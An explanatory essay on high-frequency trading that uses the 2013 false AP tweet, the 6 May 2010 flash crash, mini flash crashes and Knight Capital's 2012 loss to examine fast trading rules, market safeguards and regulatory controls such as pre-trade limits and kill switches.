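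The machine only multiplies, adds and compares. People have already decided which signals to include and how much risk to accept, which may take them days or weeks. Slower computers estimate the weights from past trading and keep track of the firm's holdings across markets. One interviewee had written the code that combines order books the week before he spoke to MacKenzie. Another described a human judgement that is stored as a number, giving "a little bit more juice" to orders from whichever exchange was fastest.

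The slower layer also has to correct the faster one. Deutsche Börse describes the fast messages from its matching computer as preliminary and recommends that firms confirm their trades through a second, slower connection. A fast program therefore trades on a provisional record of its firm's holdings.

MacKenzie didn't press traders for their secrets, so his account probably underrepresents unusual methods. But he cross-checked it with the companies that supply the firms' communication links, and economists have found trading patterns that fit the main signals.

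### Faster or smarter

A more elaborate calculation may predict prices better and still earn less, because it takes longer. Suppose a firm gains four cents a share when its prediction is right and loses four when it is wrong. A simple rule that is right 80% of the time earns an average of 2.4 cents a share, while an elaborate rule that is right 95% of the time earns 3.6 cents. If the firm beats its rivals to the trade half the time with the simple rule and a tenth of the time with the elaborate one, it earns an average of 1.2 cents and 0.36 cents a share per opportunity. The elaborate rule does better only when few rivals are trading on the same signal, or when the opportunity lasts long enough for the extra calculation to finish.

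The same trade-off applies to the links between cities. In *The Long and the Short End of the Latency Spectrum*, a set of slides for Deutsche Börse, Schlamp (2023) reports that short-wave radio gives firms trading in Europe a 9-millisecond advantage over the usual combination of microwave and fibre. It carries very little data, so a firm using it has to decide in advance which few facts about the American market to send. Schlamp also describes a "faster not smarter" limit and asks whether firms' reaction times have already reached their lower bound.

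Simple rules are also predictable. In spoofing, a trader places buy orders that she does not intend to complete, waits for fast programs to raise their prices in response to the apparent demand, then sells to them and cancels the orders. American prosecutors now treat this as a crime. More sophisticated programs can exploit the same predictability legally by learning how a rival's program responds to particular events and trading just before it does.

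MacKenzie's interviewees were already using machine learning for that purpose by 2018. They used it to search enormous records for patterns that were probably the work of a single program, and it supplemented the simple responses rather than replacing them. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect because firms guard their methods. A large model almost certainly can't run in the 43 nanoseconds available at Eurex, especially when the system starts replying before the price has arrived. Machine learning can still choose the weights beforehand, and a small trained model could probably run on an FPGA when a firm has a microsecond or so to respond. The fastest reactions still seem to be simple, even where the research behind them has become much more sophisticated.

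### A market maker's rule

Consider an invented program that makes a market in SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, when a share costs $150.00. Its rule has four parts:

1. Offer to buy 500 shares at one cent below the current estimate of their value, and to sell 500 at one cent above.
2. If the E-mini moves by two price steps or more, cancel both offers and quote again around the new estimate.
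3. If holdings reach 5,000 shares, stop buying until they fall.
4. If the day's loss reaches $5,000, cancel everything, sell the holdings and wait for a person.

One step in the E-mini is a quarter of an index point, worth about 2.5 cents on a share of SPY. MacKenzie heard a four-step jump given as an example of an unmistakable signal. Such a jump raises the value of SPY to about $150.10 while the program is still offering 500 shares at $150.01. If a rival accepts the offer before the program cancels it, the program loses nine cents a share, or $45. Buying 500 shares from one customer and selling them to another earns only $10.

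The program should therefore cancel even when the signal is doubtful. If a false alarm costs it a $10 profit and a missed warning costs it $45, cancelling pays whenever the chance that the jump is genuine exceeds 10/(10 + 45), or about 18%. Specialist market makers told MacKenzie that they need speed almost entirely for defence, and that their programs aim to "get out of the way". Taking someone else's offer requires a stronger signal, because it usually costs at least a cent more per share than waiting for someone to accept the program's own.

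*Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) models a more aggressive rule. When a share's value jumps, the fast market maker cancels its own offers, tries to trade against any outdated offers from others, and immediately quotes at the new price.

The people who wrote the SPY program could spend a week debating each number. They even included the fourth part of the rule in case they had misjudged something else. But the rule's conditions refer only to prices, holdings or losses, not to why the E-mini has moved.

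### The tweet of 23 April 2013

At 13:07:50 New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". In just over two minutes, a Toronto-listed fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95%. An AP writer announced at 13:10:02 that the agency had been hacked, and a White House correspondent said four seconds later that they suspected this too. Baldauf and Mollner, who assembled this timeline, found that the fund recovered as quickly as it had fallen. The agency's formal statement followed at 13:12 (Associated Press 2013).

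In New York the Dow Jones index fell by roughly 145 points. The spread in bond futures widened sharply, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). The American market briefly lost about $140 billion in value, though The Fiscal Times reports that the S&P 500 finished the day up 1.04%. The Gazette's *Wall St cuts gains, then bounces back after bogus AP tweet* (2013) reports that the S&P 500 fell 14 points and that the fall and recovery took about five seconds. But the Toronto records, which give the time of each trade to the second, show that the whole episode took minutes.

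When the index falls 14 points, a share of SPY falls about $1.40. Suppose the invented program is trading during this fall, and sellers' orders often reach the exchange before its cancellations do. By the time SPY is down 60 cents, the program holds its maximum of 5,000 shares, bought at an average of 30 cents below the starting price. When SPY is down $1.30, those shares have lost a dollar each, which reaches the program's $5,000 loss limit. The program sells everything at ten cents above the lowest price, and the price is already recovering when a person checks on it.

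Each part of the rule worked as intended. Without the loss limit, the program would have ended the episode with a gain of about $1,500. But if the explosions had been real and the fall had continued, the limit would have limited the firm's losses. Baldauf and Mollner think the actual fall was too small to trigger most firms' safety thresholds, so the $5,000 limit is probably tighter than usual.

The market reacted much as it would have to a real attack. Of the securities that Baldauf and Mollner could classify in Toronto, 489 had fallen by 13:10, 219 had risen and 1,405 were unchanged. Banks tended to fall and mining companies to rise. Faster market makers did better than slower ones, accepting fewer trades at old prices in the first moments and doing more business at the new prices afterwards. Baldauf and Mollner estimate that a faster participant gained 79 Canadian cents a second more than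 a slower one. However, they valued participants' holdings just before the denials appeared, so the figure measures how well the fast rules handled news that seemed true. Anyone who bought during the fall and kept the shares did better once prices recovered.

It's less clear how much of the fall came from machines reading the tweet. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which news-scanning programs treated the tweet as true. The University at Buffalo (2015) describes a study in which many financial analysts blamed high-frequency traders, but notes that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash. Two minutes is also long enough for people to read a tweet and sell. MacKenzie's evidence suggests that few programs traded on news, while nearly all of them tracked futures prices. A few people or programs acting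 on the tweet could have started the fall, and programs that had never received it could then have responded to the falling futures prices.

The danger predated the 2013 crash. In September 2008, an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy filing appeared on Google's news service as if it were current, and the airline's shares fell from nearly $12 to $3 in about fifteen minutes. Gandel (2013) reports in *Tweet Retreat* that a little less than a year before the 2013 crash, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a very similar one involving hackers, a false news story and automated retweets.

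### Why checking first can lose money

A firm that knows some reports are false might still do best to trade before checking them. Dugast and Foucault (2014), in *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals*, explain why in a model with two rounds of trading. Traders receive a report before the first round but can't tell whether it is genuine until the second. Trading in the first round requires expensive fast technology. In simplified notation, the average gain per share from that early trade is

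θ × g × (1 − m)

where θ is the chance that the report is genuine, *g* is the amount by which a genuine report changes the share's value, and *m* is the chance that early orders are heavy enough to reveal the news and move the price at once. A false report in the model contains no information about the share. If the price hasn't moved yet, trading on such a report neither gains nor loses on average.

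Suppose nine reports in ten are genuine, a genuine one changes the value of a share by $1, and early orders move the price at once half the time (*m* = 0.5). The average gain is then 0.9 × $1 × 0.5, or 45 cents a share. If being fast costs 10 cents a share, trading before checking is worthwhile. Other traders join in, which raises *m*. If there are enough of them, they keep joining until *m* is about 0.89 and the gain has fallen to 10 cents. By then almost any report moves the price immediately, whether it is genuine or not.

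A trader who acts early can still check the report and trade again in the second round, either adding to the position or reversing it. A trader who checks first can trade only in the second round, and earns less there as more traders act early. If speed is expensive enough, though, everyone in the model checks first. As its cost falls, more traders act before checking, and sudden price moves that soon reverse become more common.

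Dugast and Foucault also found that when speed gets cheaper, prices become more accurate on average in the first round of trading and no less accurate in the second. Early orders carry useful information most of the time, and later trades correct the mistakes. Evidence that fast trading improves prices on average therefore doesn't rule out more frequent brief crashes.

A firm that waited for the first clear denial of the tweet would have waited 132 seconds. If the report had been true, the firm would have started selling after most of the 1% fall. Waiting was the right choice that day because the report was false, but a firm has to choose a policy for all the reports it receives, and AP reports are usually true. A false report from a trusted source can do more damage because more traders act on it without checking. In the model, sudden reversals are most frequent at an intermediate level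 of reliability, where reports are credible enough to trade on but false often enough to matter.

The Economist suggested at the time that trading programs should look for several sources before acting. That would help if the sources were independent, but other accounts repeated the AP's tweet 4,000 times in less than five minutes, and a program that counted repetitions would have treated them as confirmation. Even a program that understood the whole sentence, as language models now can, would have found little in the wording to show that it was false. A firm that waited for an independent second source would trade more slowly on every true report, while its competitors would share the benefit of a calmer market.

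## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already well down on the day when they fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent. No news report, true or false, explained the fall. In 2013, by comparison, the market fell about 1% after people or programs acted on a false tweet from a hacked account.

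The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

### The afternoon by the clock

Investors had been nervous since the morning because they feared that Greece would default on its debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and standing offers to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. A large sale would therefore probably move the price further than usual.

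At 2:32 an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The regulators didn't name the firm, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. According to the New York Times summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the selling program and Waddell & Reed chose its settings. The firm said it sold because it feared that the European crisis would spread to the United States.

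The firm could have asked an intermediary to handle the sale or entered the orders by hand. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual orders with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it used one program, which was set to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The whole sale took about 20 minutes.

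| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini and SPY each fall about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | CME pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to rise |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares and funds collapse and recover |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
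| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the crash |

At first, other traders bought what the program sold. High-frequency firms built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold. Other firms bought the E-mini while selling SPY or the shares in the index, which spread the fall from Chicago to New York. From 2:41 the high-frequency firms began to reduce their holdings, and over four minutes they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, while the program was still selling.

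By 2:45:13 the high-frequency firms were largely trading with one another. In the next 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, which was less than 1% of the morning's level and roughly what the high-frequency firms were trading every half second.

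In the 13 minutes to 2:45, long-term investors who were building up holdings bought about 50,000 contracts, around ten times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. But long-term sellers sold more than 80,000, around fifteen times as many as usual, and no group of traders was willing to hold the remaining 30,000 without a large discount.

### Volume without buyers

Linking a sale to trading volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading normally means that many people are willing to buy. A seller who accounts for only one contract in eleven is also unlikely to move the price much. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from firms that bought contracts and sold them moments later. The program counted those trades in full, so it sold faster.

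A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can be. Let *B* be the number of contracts that would trade in a minute without the program, and let *S* be the number the program sells in that minute. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *k* times before somebody decides to keep it, counting the program's own sale as the first. Then:

volume this minute = B + k × S

program's sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + k × S)

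If *B* is 20,000 and the number of investors who want to own the E-mini stays the same, the program's rate of selling depends on how often each contract changes hands. If the first buyer keeps every contract, *k* is 1 and sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute. They settle at about 3,300 if each contract changes hands five times, and climb towards 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. Once *k* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, sales keep rising, because each contract the program sells adds enough volume to make it sell more than one contract in the next minute.

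Real trading is more complicated, because high-frequency firms also passed on contracts from other sellers and would have stopped when they ran out of people to trade with. But the totals show how strongly the program responded to volume. It sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or more than 6,000 a minute, mostly while the price was rising.

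That last fact suggests that the sale alone did not cause the crash. If selling at such a speed were enough to make the price collapse, the price should have collapsed again after 2:46. The same sale can be harmless or disastrous depending on how many buyers are waiting. The program did not measure this, though it could have tracked the number of standing offers to buy, or simply the price.

A price limit would have weakened the feedback, because the program would have slowed down as the E-mini fell. But Waddell & Reed was selling because it feared a further fall, so selling less as the market fell would have left it with less protection when it most wanted it. The firm's earlier mixture of programs and manual orders allowed someone to reconsider that trade-off every few minutes.

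### Five seconds

At 2:45:28 CME's matching computer stopped trading in the E-mini under a safeguard called Stop Logic, which the exchange had designed for chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level, or to buy if it rises to one. When few buyers are left, one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the computer pauses trading before executing a chain of stop orders that would move the E-mini more than 6 index points in either direction.

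Six points was a little under 0.6% of the price at the time. The E-mini had lost more than 50 points since 2:41 without triggering the safeguard, apparently because it had fallen in smaller steps. The rule was designed to detect a sudden drop through an empty order book, and it did not measure how far the price had fallen over several minutes.

During the pause, traders could send, change and cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The computer then set a single price for the orders it had collected, in the same kind of auction that opens the trading day, and went back to matching orders one by one. The regulators found that in those five seconds selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came forward. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini began to recover shortly afterwards.

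The records don't show exactly why so short a pause helped, but the auction seems a better explanation than any restraint on the large sale. In continuous trading, anyone who offered to buy 100 contracts was likely to get them at once and then see the price drop again, so it was safer to wait. During the pause, offers to buy could accumulate before any of them traded, and all the buyers would then pay the same price. Meanwhile, the high-frequency firms couldn't pass contracts to each other, and the price couldn't fall further and trigger more sales. The pause probably didn't work by restraining the large sale, since it removed only five seconds from the minute of volume on which the program based its next orders, and the program sold faster afterwards.

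Five seconds was a long time for trading programs. A signal could have made the round trip between Chicago and New Jersey more than 300 times over the fibre then in use. A program could collect prices from every market, recalculate what its firm held and replace all of its offers many times over. People had time to notice that trading had stopped and perhaps glance at another screen, but not to find out whether the cause was a faulty program, a large seller or a disaster somewhere. They still didn't know the cause by the time the E-mini started to rise.

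If the pause helped, it therefore did so by changing the conditions under which the programs traded. People contributed by choosing the six-point threshold and the five-second duration years earlier.

Kirilenko and his co-authors found some signs that high-frequency firms traded differently while the price was recovering on 6 May. In ordinary trading, these firms tended to buy in the same second that the price rose and sell in the same second that it fell. During the recovery, that link was weaker. But when the economists tested all the measured changes together, they couldn't rule out that the changes were due to chance.

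A single recovery does not prove that the pause caused it. The E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. But the price stopped falling in the same second as the pause, which makes coincidence hard to believe.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising both regulators concluded that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news. On 6 May there was no such news for traders to absorb during the pause. After the Associated Press tweet, a five-second pause would have ended long before the first denial.

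### When the buyers stopped

Stop Logic applied only to the E-mini. Shares kept trading, and the worst price falls there began at about the time the E-mini turned.

Many firms that made markets in shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved beyond set limits, so that people could check the situation before trading resumed. The fall in prices that had spread from Chicago crossed those limits, and many of the systems stopped at about 2:45. Staff then had to decide whether to switch them back on. They told regulators they had considered whether their price data were wrong, how much their firm had gained or lost that day, how much more risk it could take, and whether its computers could handle the traffic. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about, because so many kinds of security had fallen at once.

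Some firms went back to trading with wider spreads or smaller offers. Others traded by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold, they could keep up with only a few securities. A significant number left the market completely.

Firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel some trades afterwards. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $12 that were worth $40 a few minutes earlier, then sells them at $30, expecting to make $18,000. If the exchanges cancel only the purchase because its price was too low, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own. It must buy them back at $40, and loses $10,000. The firms best able to stop a collapse by buying therefore had a reason to avoid the shares that had fallen furthest.

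Orders to sell kept coming, many of them from ordinary investors who had left stop orders with their brokers. Wholesale firms normally fill a large proportion of such orders by buying the shares for their own account. That afternoon they started sending most of these orders to the exchanges, where there were already too few buyers.

Market makers had to keep offers to buy and sell in place at all times. Those that didn't want to trade complied by posting "stub quotes", offers at prices such as one cent or $100,000 that they never expected anybody to accept. Once the real offers had gone, an order to sell at the best available price could reach a stub quote. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded at a cent.

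About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from that level. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all of these trades. Trades below the 60% threshold stood, so an investor whose shares had sold for 55% less than their 2:40 price had no trade cancelled.

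CME and the share-trading firms both used automatic pauses, with very different results. CME stopped and restarted buyers and sellers together, while the firms withdrew their own offers to buy as other people's orders to sell kept arriving. Stopping was prudent for a single firm and would have done little harm if its rivals had kept trading. But the firms had similar safeguards and watched the same prices, so many stopped at once. That June, the SEC approved a rule that instead halts all trading in a share for five minutes after a 10% move, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

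### The dispute over causes

The steepest part of the crash took less than five minutes. But the regulators took 12 days to publish preliminary findings and almost five months to publish the full ones, according to the release dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They concluded that a large automatic sale had set off the crash in a market that was already fragile. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted this from the start.

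Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected early on that the program's orders never traded immediately against standing offers to buy. If so, the program had waited for buyers to come to it and could hardly have driven the price down by itself. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades, found that about half of the program's orders were to sell at whatever price was available, while the other half set a minimum price. So the program did sell aggressively, but less so than the regulators' phrase "without regard to price" suggests.

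The role of the high-frequency firms has been harder to establish. Kirilenko, Kyle and their co-authors used the CFTC's confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any one time. For example, an account's end-of-day holding had to average no more than 5% of what it had traded. They sorted the accounts using only the three days before the crash, so that behaviour during the crash couldn't affect the grouping. They called the 16 most active qualifying accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest of them, nearly 200 on a typical day, "Market Makers".

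The high-frequency group traded during the crash much as it had on the days before. It never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and it and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000, compared with a sale of 75,000. The slower market makers did change how they traded. They also kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause, whereas the high-frequency group sold about 2,000 of its contracts shortly before it.

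Kirilenko and colleagues also examined trading around price changes on ordinary days. When the best selling price was about to rise, the high-frequency group did 58% of the immediate buying in the last 100 contracts at the old price, compared with 34% in general. Once the price had risen, its share dropped to 15%. Its members took the last offers at the old price and then mostly waited, a pattern consistent with latency arbitrage. They sold in much the same way when the price was about to fall, and the pattern on 6 May was similar.

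In a May 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading immediately, ahead of everyone else. In the version published in 2017, they show only that these traders' pattern of trading didn't change while prices fell, and they avoid causal conclusions because prices and holdings affect each other. The earlier claim is plausible, since a firm that takes the last offer to buy at each price makes the price drop to the next level sooner. But nobody has been able to compare the crash with the same afternoon without such firms. High-frequency traders may also have slowed the fall at the start, when they were buying.

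If the weaker claim is right, testing programs may not be enough to prevent crashes. A careful inspection on 5 May would have found the high-frequency programs behaving almost exactly as they did the next afternoon, because they didn't malfunction or switch to an unusual strategy during the crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on how trading is split between markets. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers what they call suggestive evidence that firms stopped trading between the E-mini and related securities, which left the seller dependent on whoever was buying in Chicago. In INSEAD Knowledge they add that the prices of individual shares stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

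Both this and the regulators' finding that such firms carried the fall from Chicago to New York can be true, but at different moments. The E-mini and SPY fell together between 2:41 and 2:44, which suggests that the link between them was working. The regulators say the price may have moved so fast in the last seconds before the pause that these firms were unable or unwilling to buy enough. By then SPY's standing offers to buy had fallen to about a quarter of their morning level, equivalent to some 1,200 E-mini contracts, and the E-mini's had fallen to less than 1% of theirs. A seller who could trade only the E-mini couldn't sell to the remaining SPY buyers in New Jersey.

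In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao and alleged that he had contributed to it. Sarao traded the E-mini from his parents' house in west London. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and kept moving them so that they hardly ever traded. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year.

Sarao's guilt doesn't establish that he caused the crash. According to prosecutors, he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash. Economists who later reconstructed the entire order book to the millisecond, including orders that never traded, considered it highly unlikely that his spoofing was the cause. They found the records consistent with the regulators' account of a large sale in a weak market. Sarao may have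 slightly weakened the market in the hours before the crash, when news from Greece was also weakening it.

The sale is still the most likely trigger. It was by far the largest of the day, and prices fell sharply within minutes of its start. But the same firm had sold as much before without a crash, so other factors must also have contributed: the lack of buyers, the high-frequency firms' low limits on what they would hold, and probably the failing links between markets. One afternoon's records aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

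### Crashes shorter than a second

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it on their screens. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for crashes too short to watch. They counted a crash whenever a price fell by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, ticking down at least ten times without ticking up. They counted sudden rises in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and rises in total, or about 14 on an average trading day.

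Johnson and his co-authors noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to recognise that the king is in check, which is longer than many of the events lasted. The sizes of the shortest events followed a different statistical pattern from those of longer ones, which they interpreted as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. In their explanation, only a few strategies are simple enough to run at such speeds, so many programs use the same ones. When those programs all sell at once, no slower trader can react in time to buy from them.

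MacKenzie's interviewees described a small number of signals, which makes this plausible. But price records can't show how many programs took part in an event. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon proposed a simpler cause in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They studied four especially volatile months from the same years and attributed most of the crashes to single large orders of a type called an intermarket sweep order.

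Sweep orders exist because American rules generally bar an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than the best one on another exchange. A trader can use a sweep order to avoid the delay of checking other exchanges if the trader also sends orders to take the best price on each of them. The rules don't protect offers behind the best one at each exchange.

Suppose exchange A has offers to buy 100 shares at $20.00 and 100 more at every cent below that. Exchange B has offers to buy 100 shares at $20.00 and 5,000 at $19.99. A trader in a hurry to sell 2,000 shares sends 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and 1,900 to A. The order at A uses up nineteen offers one after another, and the last shares sell at $19.82. The price has ticked down 18 times and fallen 0.9% within a few milliseconds, which counts as a crash by Johnson's definition. Yet buyers at B would have taken nearly all of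 those shares at $19.99.

A single impatient seller can cause a crash of this sort in a market split between exchanges, even if no other programs are competing. The seller need not be a high-frequency firm, since a fund's order-splitting program could send the sweep order. This explanation also fits the definition of ten ticks in a row, because one large order tends to produce an unbroken run of them. Golub, Keane and Poon therefore seem to have the better explanation for most of the events, though some of the 18,520 could still be the result of programs reacting to one another. In either case, nobody could have intervened once the event had started. The remedies would differ, because a regulator can change the rule on sweep orders far more easily than it can make rival firms choose different strategies.

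In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied the most extreme 0.1% of price changes over ten-second intervals, using Nasdaq data that, unlike price records, identified the trades of high-frequency firms. On average, these firms traded against the extreme movements, buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. The researchers found little evidence that the firms caused the movements.

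High-frequency firms absorbed other people's sales when one share moved sharply by itself, but when several shares moved sharply at the same time, the firms took more standing offers than they supplied.

A limit on a firm's total holdings would produce this result. For example, a firm that makes a market in 100 companies might be willing to hold $10 million of shares in total. It can buy $1 million of one company's shares during a panic. If the panic hits all 100, the firm reaches its limit after buying an average of $100,000 of each, and then it has to sell or stop buying. A fall in many shares at once is also more likely to mean bad news that the firm hasn't yet received, as the firms that withdrew on 6 May had feared. Tests of the firm's response to a panic in one company's shares at a time would have found it a dependable buyer every time.

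## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the controls inside firms

The high-frequency programs that traded through the flash crash mostly did what their owners built them to do. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital traded in a way nobody at the firm wanted. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The firm accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares, and it had risk limits, monitoring screens and a compliance department.

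The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old program on the eighth server

Knight sent orders to the market through a program called SMARS, which took in a customer's "parent" order and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old SMARS function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code, which meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

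In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a setting on each order that selects which function handles it. Setting the flag to "yes" ran the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

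SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

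### Four million trades

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. For example, if a customer wanted 500 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time, five trades would fill the order, but without a working counter the program would keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS.

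| 1 August 2012 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Customer orders that reached the old code | 212 | |
| Trades | 4 million | About 1,480 a second |
| Shares traded | 397 million | About 99 a trade |
| Shares Knight had bought and still held | $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks | |
| Shares Knight had sold without owning them | $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks | |
| Loss | $460 million | About $10.2 million a minute |

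The loss per minute is an average, and Knight realised some of the loss later, when it closed these positions. Its own orders had made the positions expensive. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held several kinds of trades. Some were trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order, so nobody could quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The monitoring program showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when volume was high. It produced no automatic alerts and didn't display account limits, so the person watching had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million.

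Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That was a natural thing to try, since the new code was the latest change. But Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders with the flag started it there as well.

### What turned a mistake into $460 million

The missed server led to the loss, but speed made it enormous. Knight lost an average of about $115 per trade. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every five seconds, would have made 540 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $62,000 at that average. The loss would probably have been smaller still, because such slow buying would hardly have moved prices.

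The loss continued because nothing stopped SMARS automatically. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. If they grew steadily, they passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. If it had stopped SMARS then, Knight would have lost around $140,000, assuming the same rate of loss. Even a loose firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the trading after a little over three minutes, and Knight would have lost about $35 million.

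Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when another desk accidentally traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### What the rules required

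The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. They must have pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. These controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, appear to be duplicates, or have a clearly wrong price or size. The broker must manage these controls directly and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

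So the law already required the limits that Knight lacked. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, after a review in which they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

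The European Union's rules came later and are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a trading firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. The European Commission also expects firms to have real-time alerts for disorderly trading and for breaches of their limits. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and its version, in the FCA Handbook's *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to establish methods for developing and testing a trading system before they deploy it or substantially update it.

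These European rules didn't exist at the time and wouldn't have applied to Knight's trading in New York anyway. But together with the American rule, they make a good list of controls to test against what happened.

| Control | Would it have stopped Knight? | At what point? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and a checked installation | Yes | Before 1 August |
| Alerts that staff had to act on | Probably | From 8:01, before the opening |
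| Size limit on each order | No | |
| Price limit on each order | In some stocks | After prices had moved a long way |
| Check for duplicate or excess orders | Yes | Almost at once |
| Limit on the number of messages | Yes, if set for each customer order | Within seconds |
| Capital limit that blocks new orders | Yes | After seconds or minutes, depending on the limit |
| Kill switch | Yes, if it also blocked new orders | When somebody decided to use it |

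To find the fault, Knight needed to test the old code after moving the counter in 2005, or compare the eight servers before the opening. Testing only the new code wouldn't have revealed it, because the new code worked on every server that had it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

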